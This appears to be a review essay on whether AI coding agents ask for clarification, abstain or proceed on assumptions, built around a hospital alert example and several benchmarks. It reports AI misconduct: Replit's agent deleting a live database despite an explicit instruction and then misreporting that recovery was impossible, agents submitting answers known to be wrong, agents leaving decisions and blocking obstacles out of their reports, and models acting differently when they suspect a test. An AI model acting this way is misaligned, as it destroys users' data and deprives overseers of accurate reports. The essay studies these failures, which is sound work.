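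A deployer can have the model describe the request and what an error would affect, and have separate code choose the threshold from a table that the hospital controls. In experiments by Lei and colleagues, language models judged the seriousness of errors fairly well. Their ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with the ranking by 25 people, although models that had to judge the risk and act on it in the same step improved much less consistently. That correlation still leaves many mistakes, so the hospital should put some categories, such as alert rules, under the strictest threshold regardless of the model's assessment. Nobody seems to have tested this arrangement on translations.

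### From answering questions to translating requests

Nearly all of these experiments used questions with short answers. Only about 4% of the questions in *UtilityBench* were coding tasks, and the paper's main results don't report them separately. The exact abstention rates are therefore weak evidence about SQL or temporal logic. The insensitivity to stakes probably applies to those tasks too, because it concerns how a model reacts to an instruction rather than what it knows about a subject. PremiseSQL, described in the first section, also gave some direct evidence that the wording of an instruction matters in translation.

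It is less certain that the case for an outside threshold carries over to translating expert intent into specifications or code. Song and colleagues' trial on hospital databases, where a separate monitor selected which answers to return, is encouraging, but at the strictest penalty the monitor returned almost nothing. A translation is also harder to judge than a trivia answer because it can be right in most respects and wrong in one.

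The reasons for doubt differ too. In a trivia test, the model is usually unsure because it doesn't know the answer, and nothing more needs to happen after it abstains. If a physician leaves out the cutoff for "high", the request is incomplete, and one question can fix it. A good confidence score for the finished code may miss this problem, because the code can correctly implement the wrong rule.

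*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) addresses a similar problem in question answering with two scores, one for whether the question has an answer and one for whether the model's answer is right. The system answers only if both scores are high enough. In models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, a threshold on the first score alone could not guarantee a wrong-answer rate below 31%. For the potassium alert, the system would ask the physician about the cutoff if the first score was low. After the physician replied, it would use the second score to decide whether to return the rule or send it to a colleague for review.

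## Benchmarks: do coding agents ask when they should?

Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 test whether coding agents ask for information that only a person can supply. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. The researchers remove information from a request and give the removed information to a simulated person, whom the agent can question.

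### Gaps that appear during the work

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) started with 150 database questions from BIRD and 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real problems in large code projects. Annotators planted 1,131 gaps in these 300 tasks, usually three to five per task. About 42% are missing information, such as a question about "quick pit stops" that doesn't define "quick". Another 36% are ambiguities, such as which countries count as the Middle East. The other 22% are contradictions, such as a request about patients who are both middle-aged and geriatric.

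Each gap has one right answer, which the agent can't find in its files or reasonably guess. The agent can discover most gaps only by exploring the database or the code. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it had access to the database and 11% when it didn't.

The agent can ask a question at any time. A language model compares the question with the list of gaps and supplies the missing information if the question asks about one of them. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question", so a broad request for more details gets no information.

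The main score, Ask-F1, combines *recall*, the share of gaps the agent asked about, with *precision*, the share of its questions that targeted a gap:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An agent that needs 50 questions to find four of five gaps has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so it scores only 14.5%.

The table shows how many tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts, first with all the information and then when it had to ask.

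| Model | Database: full information | Had to ask | Gaps asked about | Software: full information | Had to ask | Gaps asked about |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |

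The newer GPT-5.5 did much better on software, where it solved 32% of the tasks and asked about 55% of the gaps. It solved 27% of the database tasks. The best models of late 2026 are newer than GPT-5.5 and may ask more.

Claude's fall from 90.7% to 39.3% makes its questioning look worse than it was, because an agent has to resolve every gap to solve a task. If a task has four gaps and a model has an independent 61% chance of asking about each, it will ask about all four in only 14% of attempts. Its chance of doing so at least once in three attempts is 36%, close to Claude's actual 39.3%.

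The models failed in different ways. The GPT models in the table asked fewer than two questions per task and usually acted on wrong beliefs. In one case, GPT-5.4 used a column called `economic_resilience` despite having documentation stating that the column did not exist in the database. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, but only 36% of them were relevant. Claude sometimes noticed a problem and did nothing about it. In 20 of its failures on database tasks, it pursued the wrong goal or made something up, and in eight of those it submitted an answer despite clear evidence that the answer was wrong.

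Trinh and colleagues also trained an open model with 32 billion parameters, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. The model earned 0.3 points for a relevant question, lost 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one, and received a final bonus based on the share of gaps it had found. Leaving the bonus aside, asking a question raises the expected score if it has more than a 25% chance of being relevant. On 30 new tasks of each kind, the trained model found more gaps, asked a larger share of relevant questions and solved more tasks. A model trained only on database tasks also improved on software tasks, and vice versa, though by less. This suggests that asking is partly a general skill, but 30 tasks of each kind is a small sample.

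### Telling incomplete requests from complete ones

Every HiL-Bench task has gaps, so the benchmark can't measure whether an agent avoids asking questions when a request is complete. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou et al., 2025) paired each of 500 reports of software problems with a summary that left out details such as error messages. GPT-4o wrote the summaries and played the user, who knew the full report.

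The six models hardly ever asked a question unless the prompt told them to. Even when encouraged to ask, most could not tell the summaries from the complete reports. Only Claude Sonnet 4 (89% accuracy) and Claude Sonnet 3.5 (84%) distinguished them well. Accuracy weights needless questions and missed gaps equally, so an intermediary for alert rules would need a test that weights missed gaps more heavily.

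When the prompt required the models to ask, all six solved significantly more of the summarised problems. Claude Sonnet 4's success rate rose to 89% of its rate on the complete reports, and Llama 3.1 70B's rose to 54%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, but the result suggests that a model can use answers well and still fail to ask for them.

One remedy, proposed in *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026), is a second agent that reviews what the coding agent is about to do and requests clarification if necessary. Another is to test each possible question before asking it.

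### Questions whose answers would change the program

*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that asks a question only if it has evidence that the answer would change what the program does. A model first lists possible questions with two plausible answers to each, then discards questions that are irrelevant or already answered in the request.

For the potassium alert, one question might be whether "two consecutive results" means two in a row or two within a day. CONTRA would write three programs for each answer and run all six on at least seven test patients. For each patient, an answer's result is the one that at least two of its three programs give, which makes it less likely that a bug in one program will look like a difference in meaning. The question qualifies if the two answers give different results for any patient, such as one with high readings on Monday and Thursday.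 After each reply, CONTRA checks whether its remaining questions are still necessary.

This applies part of the value-of-information rule from the theory section, under which a question is worth nothing if every answer leads to the same result. But CONTRA invents its test inputs, so it might well ask how to average the film prices even if both methods return $2.00 on the analyst's database. For a query that will run only once, comparing the two versions on the actual data would be better.

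Fang and colleagues compared four methods on 499 short programming problems, 80 of which were complete. Each method could ask up to five questions per problem. The table shows averages over four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Method | Questions that targeted a gap | Gaps asked about | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The model decides whether to ask | 41.6% | 19.3% | 25.3% |
| A second agent reviews the decision (*Ask or Assume?*) | 33.0% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
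| Asks when sampled programs disagree (ClarifyGPT) | 16.6% | 28.3% | 20.4% |
| CONTRA | 45.4% | 38.0% | 41.2% |

The second agent found a few more gaps but also asked more needless questions. ClarifyGPT had low precision because programs written for the same request can give different results for reasons the user can't clarify, such as a bug. Ziletti and D'Ambrosi tried to measure this difference between ambiguity and instability on patient records.

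Asking better questions improved the programs only slightly. On the incomplete problems, GPT-5.5's programs were correct 62.5% of the time when the model decided for itself whether to ask and 64.6% of the time with CONTRA. For Gemini, the figures were 56.1% and 57.3%. The models may often have guessed the missing details correctly, and even CONTRA missed more than 60% of the gaps.

CONTRA also treats all differences in behaviour alike. A question about the wording of the alert message and one about which patients trigger the alert would both qualify, and the system has no way to rank the second higher, even though it matters far more. Applying the full rule would require a probability for each answer and an estimate of the harm from each wrong guess.

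A question can also be worth less than it seems if the agent handles the answer badly. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures a question's value during training by running the agent several times from the same point in a task. In some runs the agent asks the question first, and in others it carries on as it would have anyway. The question's value is the difference between the average results. A small model learns to predict this value, and the agent asks only when the prediction is above zero.

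With a small open model, this method solved 63.7% of travel-planning tasks, compared with 50.5% for the best alternative. It came first on all ten tests, though by less than a percentage point on two. Huang and colleagues also tried guiding the training by how much an answer reveals about the user, and the results were worse on all six tests where they compared the two. This supports Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' objection to choosing questions that way. None of these tests involved writing code, and training requires repeated runs with the same user, which is practical only if the user is simulated.

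### When to ask

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* measured how the value of an answer changes as an agent works. The researchers removed one piece of information from each of 84 tasks and supplied it at different points, without waiting for the agent to ask. A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. The table shows results for tasks that require software tools such as search services and databases.

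| When the agent got the information | Solved, goal missing | Solved, data source missing |
|---|---:|---:|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Information about the goal lost about three-quarters of its value between the 10% and 30% points, because nearly everything an agent does depends on the goal. Clarification after the midpoint can still help, contrary to the claim in the paper's abstract that it is always worse than none. On software repairs with a missing rule, agents that learned the rule at the 90% point solved 68% of the tasks, while those that never learned it solved 56%. All these figures come from small samples.

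When the same researchers let models ask questions on workplace tasks, the models asked late or not at all. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

HiL-Bench seems to suggest the opposite, since most of its gaps are invisible until the agent has started. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an arrangement that can deal with both problems. They built 100 tasks from real jobs on the freelance site Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent inspects the supplied files, questions a simulated client with no time limit, and then writes the software without further help. It succeeds only if the software passes every acceptance test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, with 67%, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 60%.

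The researchers also tested two cheaper models under other conditions.

| Model | No questions | Questions during coding | Questions before coding | All requirements supplied |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 26% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 13% | 39% | 71% |

Asking made a very large difference, and asking before coding worked much better than mixing questions with coding. Li and colleagues suggest that an agent that learns requirements while it codes may confuse its old assumptions with the new answers. Stronger models might cope better. It seems that an intermediary should first look for answers itself, then ask its remaining questions before it starts writing. For example, it could check how the hospital stores potassium results and whether a standard cutoff is on file, then ask the physician about anything still unresolved.

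The agents in SWE-Clar also stopped asking too soon. When they ended the conversation, the client had fully explained only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements on average, depending on the model.

### Proceeding on a stated assumption

Instead of asking, an agent can choose an interpretation of the request, do the work and state what it assumed. The user doesn't have to wait, and may find it easier to correct a finished result than to answer an abstract question. But this works only if the user notices any wrong assumptions and somebody can still undo the work.

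Agents do the first of these badly. Fang and colleagues built a version of CONTRA that reviews the decisions of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, after it finishes. In one demonstration, Claude Code was asked to add support for Brotli, a compression format, to a Python package. It reported that it had done so, but didn't mention that the package still accepted versions of another library too old to support Brotli, so some users would not get the feature. Over 40 tasks, the review process listed 262 decisions, 116 of which were missing from the agent's own reports. For only 3% of the decisions it did report, Claude Code explained what the request had left open, what it chose and what the alternative was. With the reviewer, this rose to 46%.

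Whether proceeding is cheaper than asking depends mostly on two costs: undoing the work, and a wrong assumption that nobody notices. Let p be the chance that the assumption is wrong, m the chance that the user misses a wrong assumption, r the cost of reading the statement, u the cost of undoing and redoing the work, and C the cost of an error that goes unnoticed. Proceeding then costs on average

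r + p[(1 − m)u + mC].

The table uses invented figures. The assumption is wrong 30% of the time, and the user misses one wrong assumption in five. The penalty is 1 for reading the statement and 5 for answering a question.

| Work | Cost of undoing it | Cost of an unnoticed error | Average cost of proceeding | Better choice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| A query for one chart | 1 | 20 | 2.4 | proceed |
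| A day's programming | 60 | 20 | 16.6 | ask |
| A potassium alert | 1 | 1,000 | 61.2 | ask |

The alert is as easy to rewrite as the query, but an unnoticed error in it is far worse. Proceeding without asking would be better only if the physician caught about 99% of wrong assumptions. For the programming task, asking is better even if the user catches every wrong assumption, because so much work depends on the answer.

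Some effects can't be undone. A hospital can withdraw a faulty alert rule, but too late for the patients it has already missed. Making an assumption is much safer if the hospital first runs the rule on past records, without sending alerts, and shows the physician which patients it would have flagged under each interpretation.

Asking the user doesn't help when the user doesn't know that anything is missing. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks for a module that retries the payment. The shop's logs show that most of the timed-out payments had gone through, so an agent that follows the instruction will charge customers twice. The owner doesn't know this, so the agent needs to read the logs.

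On 64 tasks of this kind, eight leading models succeeded 53 to 67 percentage points less often than when the instructions were complete. The agents could submit their work up to four times, and a simulated user described one problem after each failure. This did not close the gap, which is some evidence against relying on later corrections. But each task had five requirements, and in 89% of tasks the first instruction covered at most one, so the three corrections an agent could use were too few to reveal all the rest.

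### Simulated people and planted gaps

Most of the simulated people in these benchmarks are better informed and more patient than real ones. They answer at once, know all the requirements and stick to them. They still make mistakes, though. In SWE-Clar, a second model reviewed the simulated client's replies before the agent saw them. It sent back 561 of 4,418 for revision, and about 300 of those were wrong.

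Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Just Ask*, simulated three kinds of user found in real conversations with coding agents: experts who answer precisely, people who stay vague, and people who change their minds. Averaged over six models, 45% of questions to experts clarified at least one requirement, compared with 18% for vague users and 21% for those who changed their minds. GPT-5.6 Sol typically stopped after two or three rounds with an expert but continued for 14 or 15 with a vague user, by which point a real person would probably have lost patience.

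Real users also can't answer every question. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) found that people who report software problems can usually describe what they saw, but not the program's internal state. The researchers trained a small model to ask only about details that affect success and that users are likely to know. A coding agent solved about as many problems with answers to the small model's questions as with answers to GPT-5's, but the small model asked 3.0 questions per problem, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5.

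Planted gaps may also exaggerate how much agents need to ask. HiL-Bench excluded any gap with a common default, such as making three attempts before giving up, because an experienced developer could guess it. Real requests are full of such gaps, and asking about each one would be a nuisance. The summaries in Ambig-SWE also left out more technical detail than real incomplete reports usually do. The benchmarks' success rates are therefore poor estimates of how often agents fail in ordinary use.

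The scores also give every gap the same weight and penalise needless questions heavily. Suppose a request has four gaps. One agent asks 20 questions and finds all four, for an Ask-F1 of 33%. Another asks two questions, both relevant, and guesses the other two answers, for an Ask-F1 of 67%. If both guesses are wrong, the first agent does less harm overall whenever a wrong guess is more than 9 times as harmful as a question. At the potassium alert's ratio of 50, counting each question as 1 unit of harm, the first agent's total is 20 and the second's is 102.

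HiL-Bench's results include a milder case. On database tasks, the open model Kimi K2.6 had a higher Ask-F1 than Gemini 3.1 Pro (52% vs. 44%), although it asked about fewer gaps (43% vs. 59%) and solved fewer tasks (29% vs. 35%). Even recall can mislead when gaps differ in importance. An agent that asks about the alert's name, colour and wording but guesses the cutoff has found three of the four gaps but missed the one that could harm a patient.

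## Usage data and developers' rules for deployed assistants

Most of the users in the benchmarks were simulated. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined real use, with records from late 2025 and early 2026. It covered 500,000 sampled sessions with Claude Code and 998,481 *tool calls*, which are single actions such as running a program or sending a message. The tool calls came through Anthropic's public API, the interface that lets other companies build Claude into their own software. For privacy reasons the researchers could not read the records, so Claude classified them.

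### How often Claude Code asks

Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1%, according to the software company Cosmic. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

The table shows the most common reasons for each kind of stop, across tasks of all levels of complexity.

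| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
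| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only the 13% are clearly questions about what the user meant. Some of the 35% may be too, since two approaches can correspond to two readings of a request, but others are probably technical choices. Stopping for a missing password shows little about an agent's judgement, because it can't continue without access.

Users most often interrupt Claude to give context or a correction, which may mean that Claude should have asked a question first. If this reason also accounts for 32% of interruptions on the most complex tasks, users stepped in for it in about 2% of turns there. That estimate leaves out errors that users didn't notice while Claude was still working.

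### Asking often and asking well

These figures are consistent with HiL-Bench, where Claude missed most of the gaps in software tasks, because the usage data measure how often Claude asks, while the benchmark measures whether it asks about the right things.

Suppose that 10 of every 100 turns on simple tasks need a question, and Claude asks in 7 of them. On complex tasks, 40 of every 100 turns need one, and Claude asks in 16. Claude asks more than twice as often on complex tasks, but it misses 60% of the necessary questions, compared with 30% on simple tasks. If some of the 16 questions were unnecessary, it misses even more. Anthropic's finding is as consistent with these invented figures as it is with Claude asking exactly when it should.

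Anthropic takes the increase as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Product features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before it changes anything, may also affect the rate.

A later Anthropic study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examined who made the decisions in about 400,000 sessions. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, and Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as what code to write. An intermediary can't rely on this distinction, because a choice that looks like execution can determine what the answer means. How to average the film prices is one such choice, and an analyst who leaves it to the agent lets the agent decide part of the question.

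The study can't show how often that goes wrong. Its strictest measure of success requires evidence such as passing tests, saved work or the user's explicit approval, and a query that computes the wrong average could have all three.

### Actions that nobody can undo

About 0.8% of the tool calls on the public API appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. The 73% figure is probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

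The API's 0.8% rate of irreversible actions is low for a single action, but the risk adds up over a whole task. A typical Claude Code session has about four turns, with around ten actions in each. If irreversible actions were spread evenly at that rate, more than a quarter of such sessions would contain at least one. They probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so fewer sessions would contain one, but the risk would be higher in sessions involving that work.

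The figure also leaves out most of the harm that concerns an intermediary. A read-only database query is harmless in itself because it changes no data, even if it returns a wrong number that leads a manager to close a ward. The count also excludes the patients whom a faulty potassium alert misses before somebody withdraws it.

Agents can do damage by acting on an assumption, as two accidents in July 2025 showed. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, to move the contents of a folder into a new one. By Gupta's account, the command to create the new folder failed, and the agent carried on as if it had worked. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist renames the file instead, so each file took the same name and overwrote the one before, leaving only the last.

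In the same month, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was trying out Replit's coding agent. He had told it to make no more changes without permission, but it wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him that the data could not be restored. He tried anyway and got the data back.

Asking more questions would not obviously have prevented either accident. Gemini CLI needed to check whether the folder existed, and asking the user would have been no more reliable. Replit's agent already had a clear instruction and broke it. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, so that an agent working on a test database can't reach a live one. Two anecdotes can't show how common such accidents are, but they suggest that a check or an access restriction before a destructive step can be more useful than a general readiness to ask.

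### Obstacles that go unreported

An agent can also work around a problem without mentioning it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, reports that in two tests its new models failed more often than September's GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. They did about as well as the older model on most other alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work.

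Suppose a physician asks for a potassium alert that uses the cutoff in the hospital's laboratory manual, but the manual isn't in the folder. An agent could ask for the file, pass the job to someone who has it, or say that it can't write the rule as requested. It could also write the rule with a cutoff of 5.5 and say that it chose that value. If it uses 5.5 and reports only that the alert is ready, it has failed to abstain. This is worse than an ordinary wrong guess because the agent had evidence that the required cutoff was missing.

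In the previous section's example, proceeding with the alert on a stated assumption leads to an average loss of 61.2, compared with 5 for asking a question. If the agent doesn't state its assumption and nobody notices the error, the average loss rises to 300.

OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions, but a hospital that builds its own intermediary on the same model would have to write and test similar instructions. Testing may also understate the problem. As Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety report, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor, and a model may report more candidly when a task looks like a test.

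There is also a little evidence from outside the laboratory. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*, reports that early testers complained that the models declared tasks finished too soon or looped unproductively. OpenAI believes that some of these reviewers had missed last-minute improvements.

### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI publishes its rules for model behaviour in the Model Spec, which it revised on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

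*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the revised Spec's guidance on ambiguous requests. A model should cover all the possibilities if it can, seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative, and check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection. Covering all the possibilities would work well for the film request, since the model can return both $2.00 and $1.50 and label them. It works less well for an alert, because the hospital has to decide which rule to switch on.

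The Spec is stricter about the side effects of a model's actions. The model must treat them as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. This rule is sensible because models increasingly suspect they are being tested, and one that mistakes a live database for a practice one could do great damage.

But the revision also weakened a related rule, that a model should control and communicate side effects. Users couldn't override this rule when it was at the highest level of the Spec, but now they can. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though when Mowshowitz consulted Claude Opus, its answer was that the change made no practical difference, given what users could already do. Either way, a hospital should probably not rely on the rule, because a physician in a hurry can tell the model to stop checking. Any confirmation that must happen every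 time belongs in the hospital's own software.

Anthropic's equivalent document is a constitution for Claude, published in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character with the Spec's rules of action, but the two give similar practical advice on this subject. The constitution acknowledges that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on a long task. It suggests that Claude find a way to ask its question and keep working in the meantime, or make choices that are clear and easy to reverse. Claude should take special care before a potentially destructive action, because that is when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay. If Claude can't see a way to do a task as specified, it may say so, which the GPT-6.2 models too often failed to do.

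Instructions for coding agents can instead discourage stopping. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for developers, warns that the model sometimes ends a turn before the work is done, for example by listing what remains, offering to continue, or giving up at an ordinary obstacle such as a timeout. The guide suggests telling the model to "avoid stopping while you still owe work the user asked for". It also treats asking for unnecessary approval as a fault to correct.

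### Persistence and caution

The case for persistence is strongest when the user is away. The longest 0.1% of turns in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. People who leave an agent to work for that long don't want to return to find it stopped after two minutes to ask whether to continue. They would nearly always have said yes, so the question had almost no value under the value-of-information rule.

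Approving every step isn't a good substitute for judgement. New users of Claude Code let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that a legal requirement to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but its users' behaviour supports it to some extent.

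The argument for caution is that an agent can't always tell a routine gap from an important one, and a persistent agent acts on its mistakes for longer. OpenAI's Spec adds that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" takes a decision away from the person entitled to make it. The physician is responsible for the alert and should choose the cutoff, even if the model would usually guess it correctly.

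The two kinds of advice are compatible in principle. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as filling routine gaps itself, asking when the answer could change the outcome, and waiting for a person on consequential decisions, which is close to what the theory recommends. However, this is the developer's own description, and it leaves the model with the difficult task of recognising which gaps are routine. None of these rules gives a number for "consequential" or "as needed", and in the experiments on stakes, models adjusted too little even when they were given one.

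The wording of an instruction to persist could therefore matter a lot. Anthropic's suggested line is meant to prevent pointless stops, but it might also discourage a model from asking useful questions. In an earlier experiment, small models overreacted to a line of formatting advice, though Fable 5.2 is far more capable and may well distinguish useful questions from pointless stops. A hospital can test this by giving the agent the same fifty incomplete alert requests with and without the line and counting how often it asks for the cutoff.

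## Studies of people: can experts catch what the system lets through?

The cost calculations include two numbers that describe people: the chance that an expert misses an error in a translation the intermediary returns, and the error rate of whoever does the work when the intermediary abstains. Most benchmarks use simulated people, so they can't supply either number, but researchers have measured something close to both with students, programmers and clinicians.

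How often an expert notices an error depends partly on what they see. An intermediary can show them the formula or program itself, describe it in English, or show what it does in particular cases.

### Reading the formula

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 adults to check signal temporal logic specifications for a game of capture the flag. A specification was valid only if every plan that satisfied it would win. Participants could answer that it was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that it allowed a losing plan. They got 45% of the answers right. Half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%.

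The participants leaned towards approval, so they were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Finding an error takes more effort, because the reader has to look for bad behaviour that the specification permits.

Participants saw each specification as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. They preferred the text, but the format made no detectable difference to their accuracy. People who knew formal methods tended to score higher, but the 13 who knew them best were about as confident when wrong as when right. An expert who reviews a translation of their own request would probably do better than 45%, because the game was new to every participant and checking every possible plan is harder than comparing a formula with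 a sentence.

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) came closer to that task. They tested students in an applied logic course and researchers who had used linear temporal logic before.

| Group | People | Errors when turning English into a formula | Errors when turning a formula into English |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Students, 2021 | 57 | 47% | 23% |
| Researchers, 2021 | 29 | 28% | 15% |
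| Students, 2022 | 11 | 47% | 24% |

Reading formulas was easier than writing them, which supports having a machine write the formula and a person check it. But even the researchers misread about one formula in seven. People may do better on ordinary formulas, because Greenman and colleagues chose the questions that had revealed the most misconceptions in an earlier round with 90 students.

One formula means "if the red light is on now, it will be on three steps later". Without □ ("at all times") in front, it applies only to the first moment. Four researchers and four of the 11 students in the last group read it as if the □ were there. A potassium rule with the same omission would check only a patient's first result, and a reader who expected a rule about every result might well approve it.

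People's ratings of a specification are a poor test of whether they can find its errors. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students rated a system's specifications about as highly as the correct ones. The specifications may have been good, or the students may have missed errors in them.

### Reading a paraphrase

Most experts can't read formulas, so a system can instead describe its translation in English and ask whether it is right. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme (2023) tested this in *Did You Mean...?* on 100 requests to a digital assistant, such as moving a meeting to another date. They chose requests on which the translator had low confidence, and 67 of the resulting programs were wrong. Three crowd workers compared each description with the request, and the majority decided whether the program would run.

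| Policy | Right programs run | Wrong programs run | Requests not run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Run everything | 33 | 67 | 0 |
| Run above a confidence threshold | 16 | 16 | 68 |
| Run if people accept the paraphrase | 31 | 37 | 32 |
| Translate the accepted paraphrase again and run that | 40 | 28 | 32 |

People accepted the paraphrases of 31 of the 33 correct programs, but also of 37 of the 67 wrong ones. Translating the accepted paraphrase again helped, perhaps because its wording was more regular than the user's. Even so, if confirming carries no penalty and each request not run carries a penalty of 1, this policy has the lowest total penalty only when the penalty for a wrong program is between about 0.8 and 2.4. Above 2.4, declining all of these doubtful requests would be better.

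Confirmation is more useful when most translations are right, but it still leaves many errors. Suppose 5% of alert rules are wrong and physicians accept right and wrong ones at the same rates as the crowd workers did. About 3% of the accepted rules would then be wrong, more than the 2% that Chow's rule allows when a wrong rule counts as 50 times as bad as an abstention. Physicians might do better, because they know what they meant, whereas the crowd workers were interpreting other people's requests.

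The main weakness of paraphrases is that the same paraphrase can fit two different programs. If the physician asks for an alert on "two consecutive high results", a model could describe both the in-a-row rule and the within-a-day rule in those words. The physician would recognise their own phrase and approve either rule. A more useful paraphrase of the in-a-row rule would add "even if the results are several days apart".

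Offering a list of paraphrases doesn't solve this. In a second experiment, crowd workers chose from the translator's most likely programs, each shown as a paraphrase. Excluding seven requests that the workers rewrote, they corrected five wrong programs and replaced four right ones with wrong ones. Many of the wrong choices were between paraphrases that seemed to mean the same thing.

A paraphrase can also hide an error because the model that writes it has seen the user's request. *claimcheck* (2026), a tool for checking formal specifications, uses back-translation to keep the model from copying the request's wording: the model translates the specification back into natural language without seeing the request. The model could still choose the word "consecutive" on its own, which would leave the physician no better informed.

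### Judging examples

An example avoids this problem because it shows what the program does. In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues present TiCoder, which writes several candidate programs and some tests, and runs every program on every test. It asks the user whether a test shows the right behaviour, then discards the programs that don't match the answer. It chooses the test that divides the programs most evenly, so that either answer eliminates many of them.

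In one study, 15 programmers each did three short tasks. Each task came with five programs, four faulty ones written by GPT-3.5 and one correct solution from MBPP, and the programmer had to find the correct one or say that there was none. Programmers who received only the five programs succeeded 40% of the time. Those who first judged two tests as pass or fail succeeded 84% of the time and reported much less mental effort. Those who had to supply the right output themselves succeeded 64% of the time, not significantly better than 40%. Part of the benefit is that the tests had already removed one or two wrong programs.

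The programmers also made mistakes on the tests. One task was to find the smallest number, counting from 0, that is missing from a sorted list. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6 the answer is 0. Everyone who saw the answer 0 accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that if the test had wrongly shown 3, some people might have accepted that too. A wrong verdict on a test discards every correct program, so users need a way to skip a test they are unsure about.

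Examples seem well suited to the potassium alert, since a physician can judge a patient without reading any logic. The intermediary could show the two patients from the first section, one with high results on Monday and Thursday and the other with a 4.9 between two high results on the same day. The physician's answers would show which reading of "consecutive" they meant and would expose a rule that fires on a single result. But the rule's results for both patients would look right even if it used a cutoff of 5.0 instead of 5.5. TiCoder chooses tests on which its candidates differ, so if every candidate uses 5.0, it may never show a patient with 5.2.

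### Results that look right

People who can read the code don't always check it well either. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) compared people who knew SQL and wrote their own queries with others who had an AI system write them. The AI users took about 31% less time per query and spent their effort checking what the system had written, but they got only 46% of the queries right, compared with 64% for people who wrote their own.

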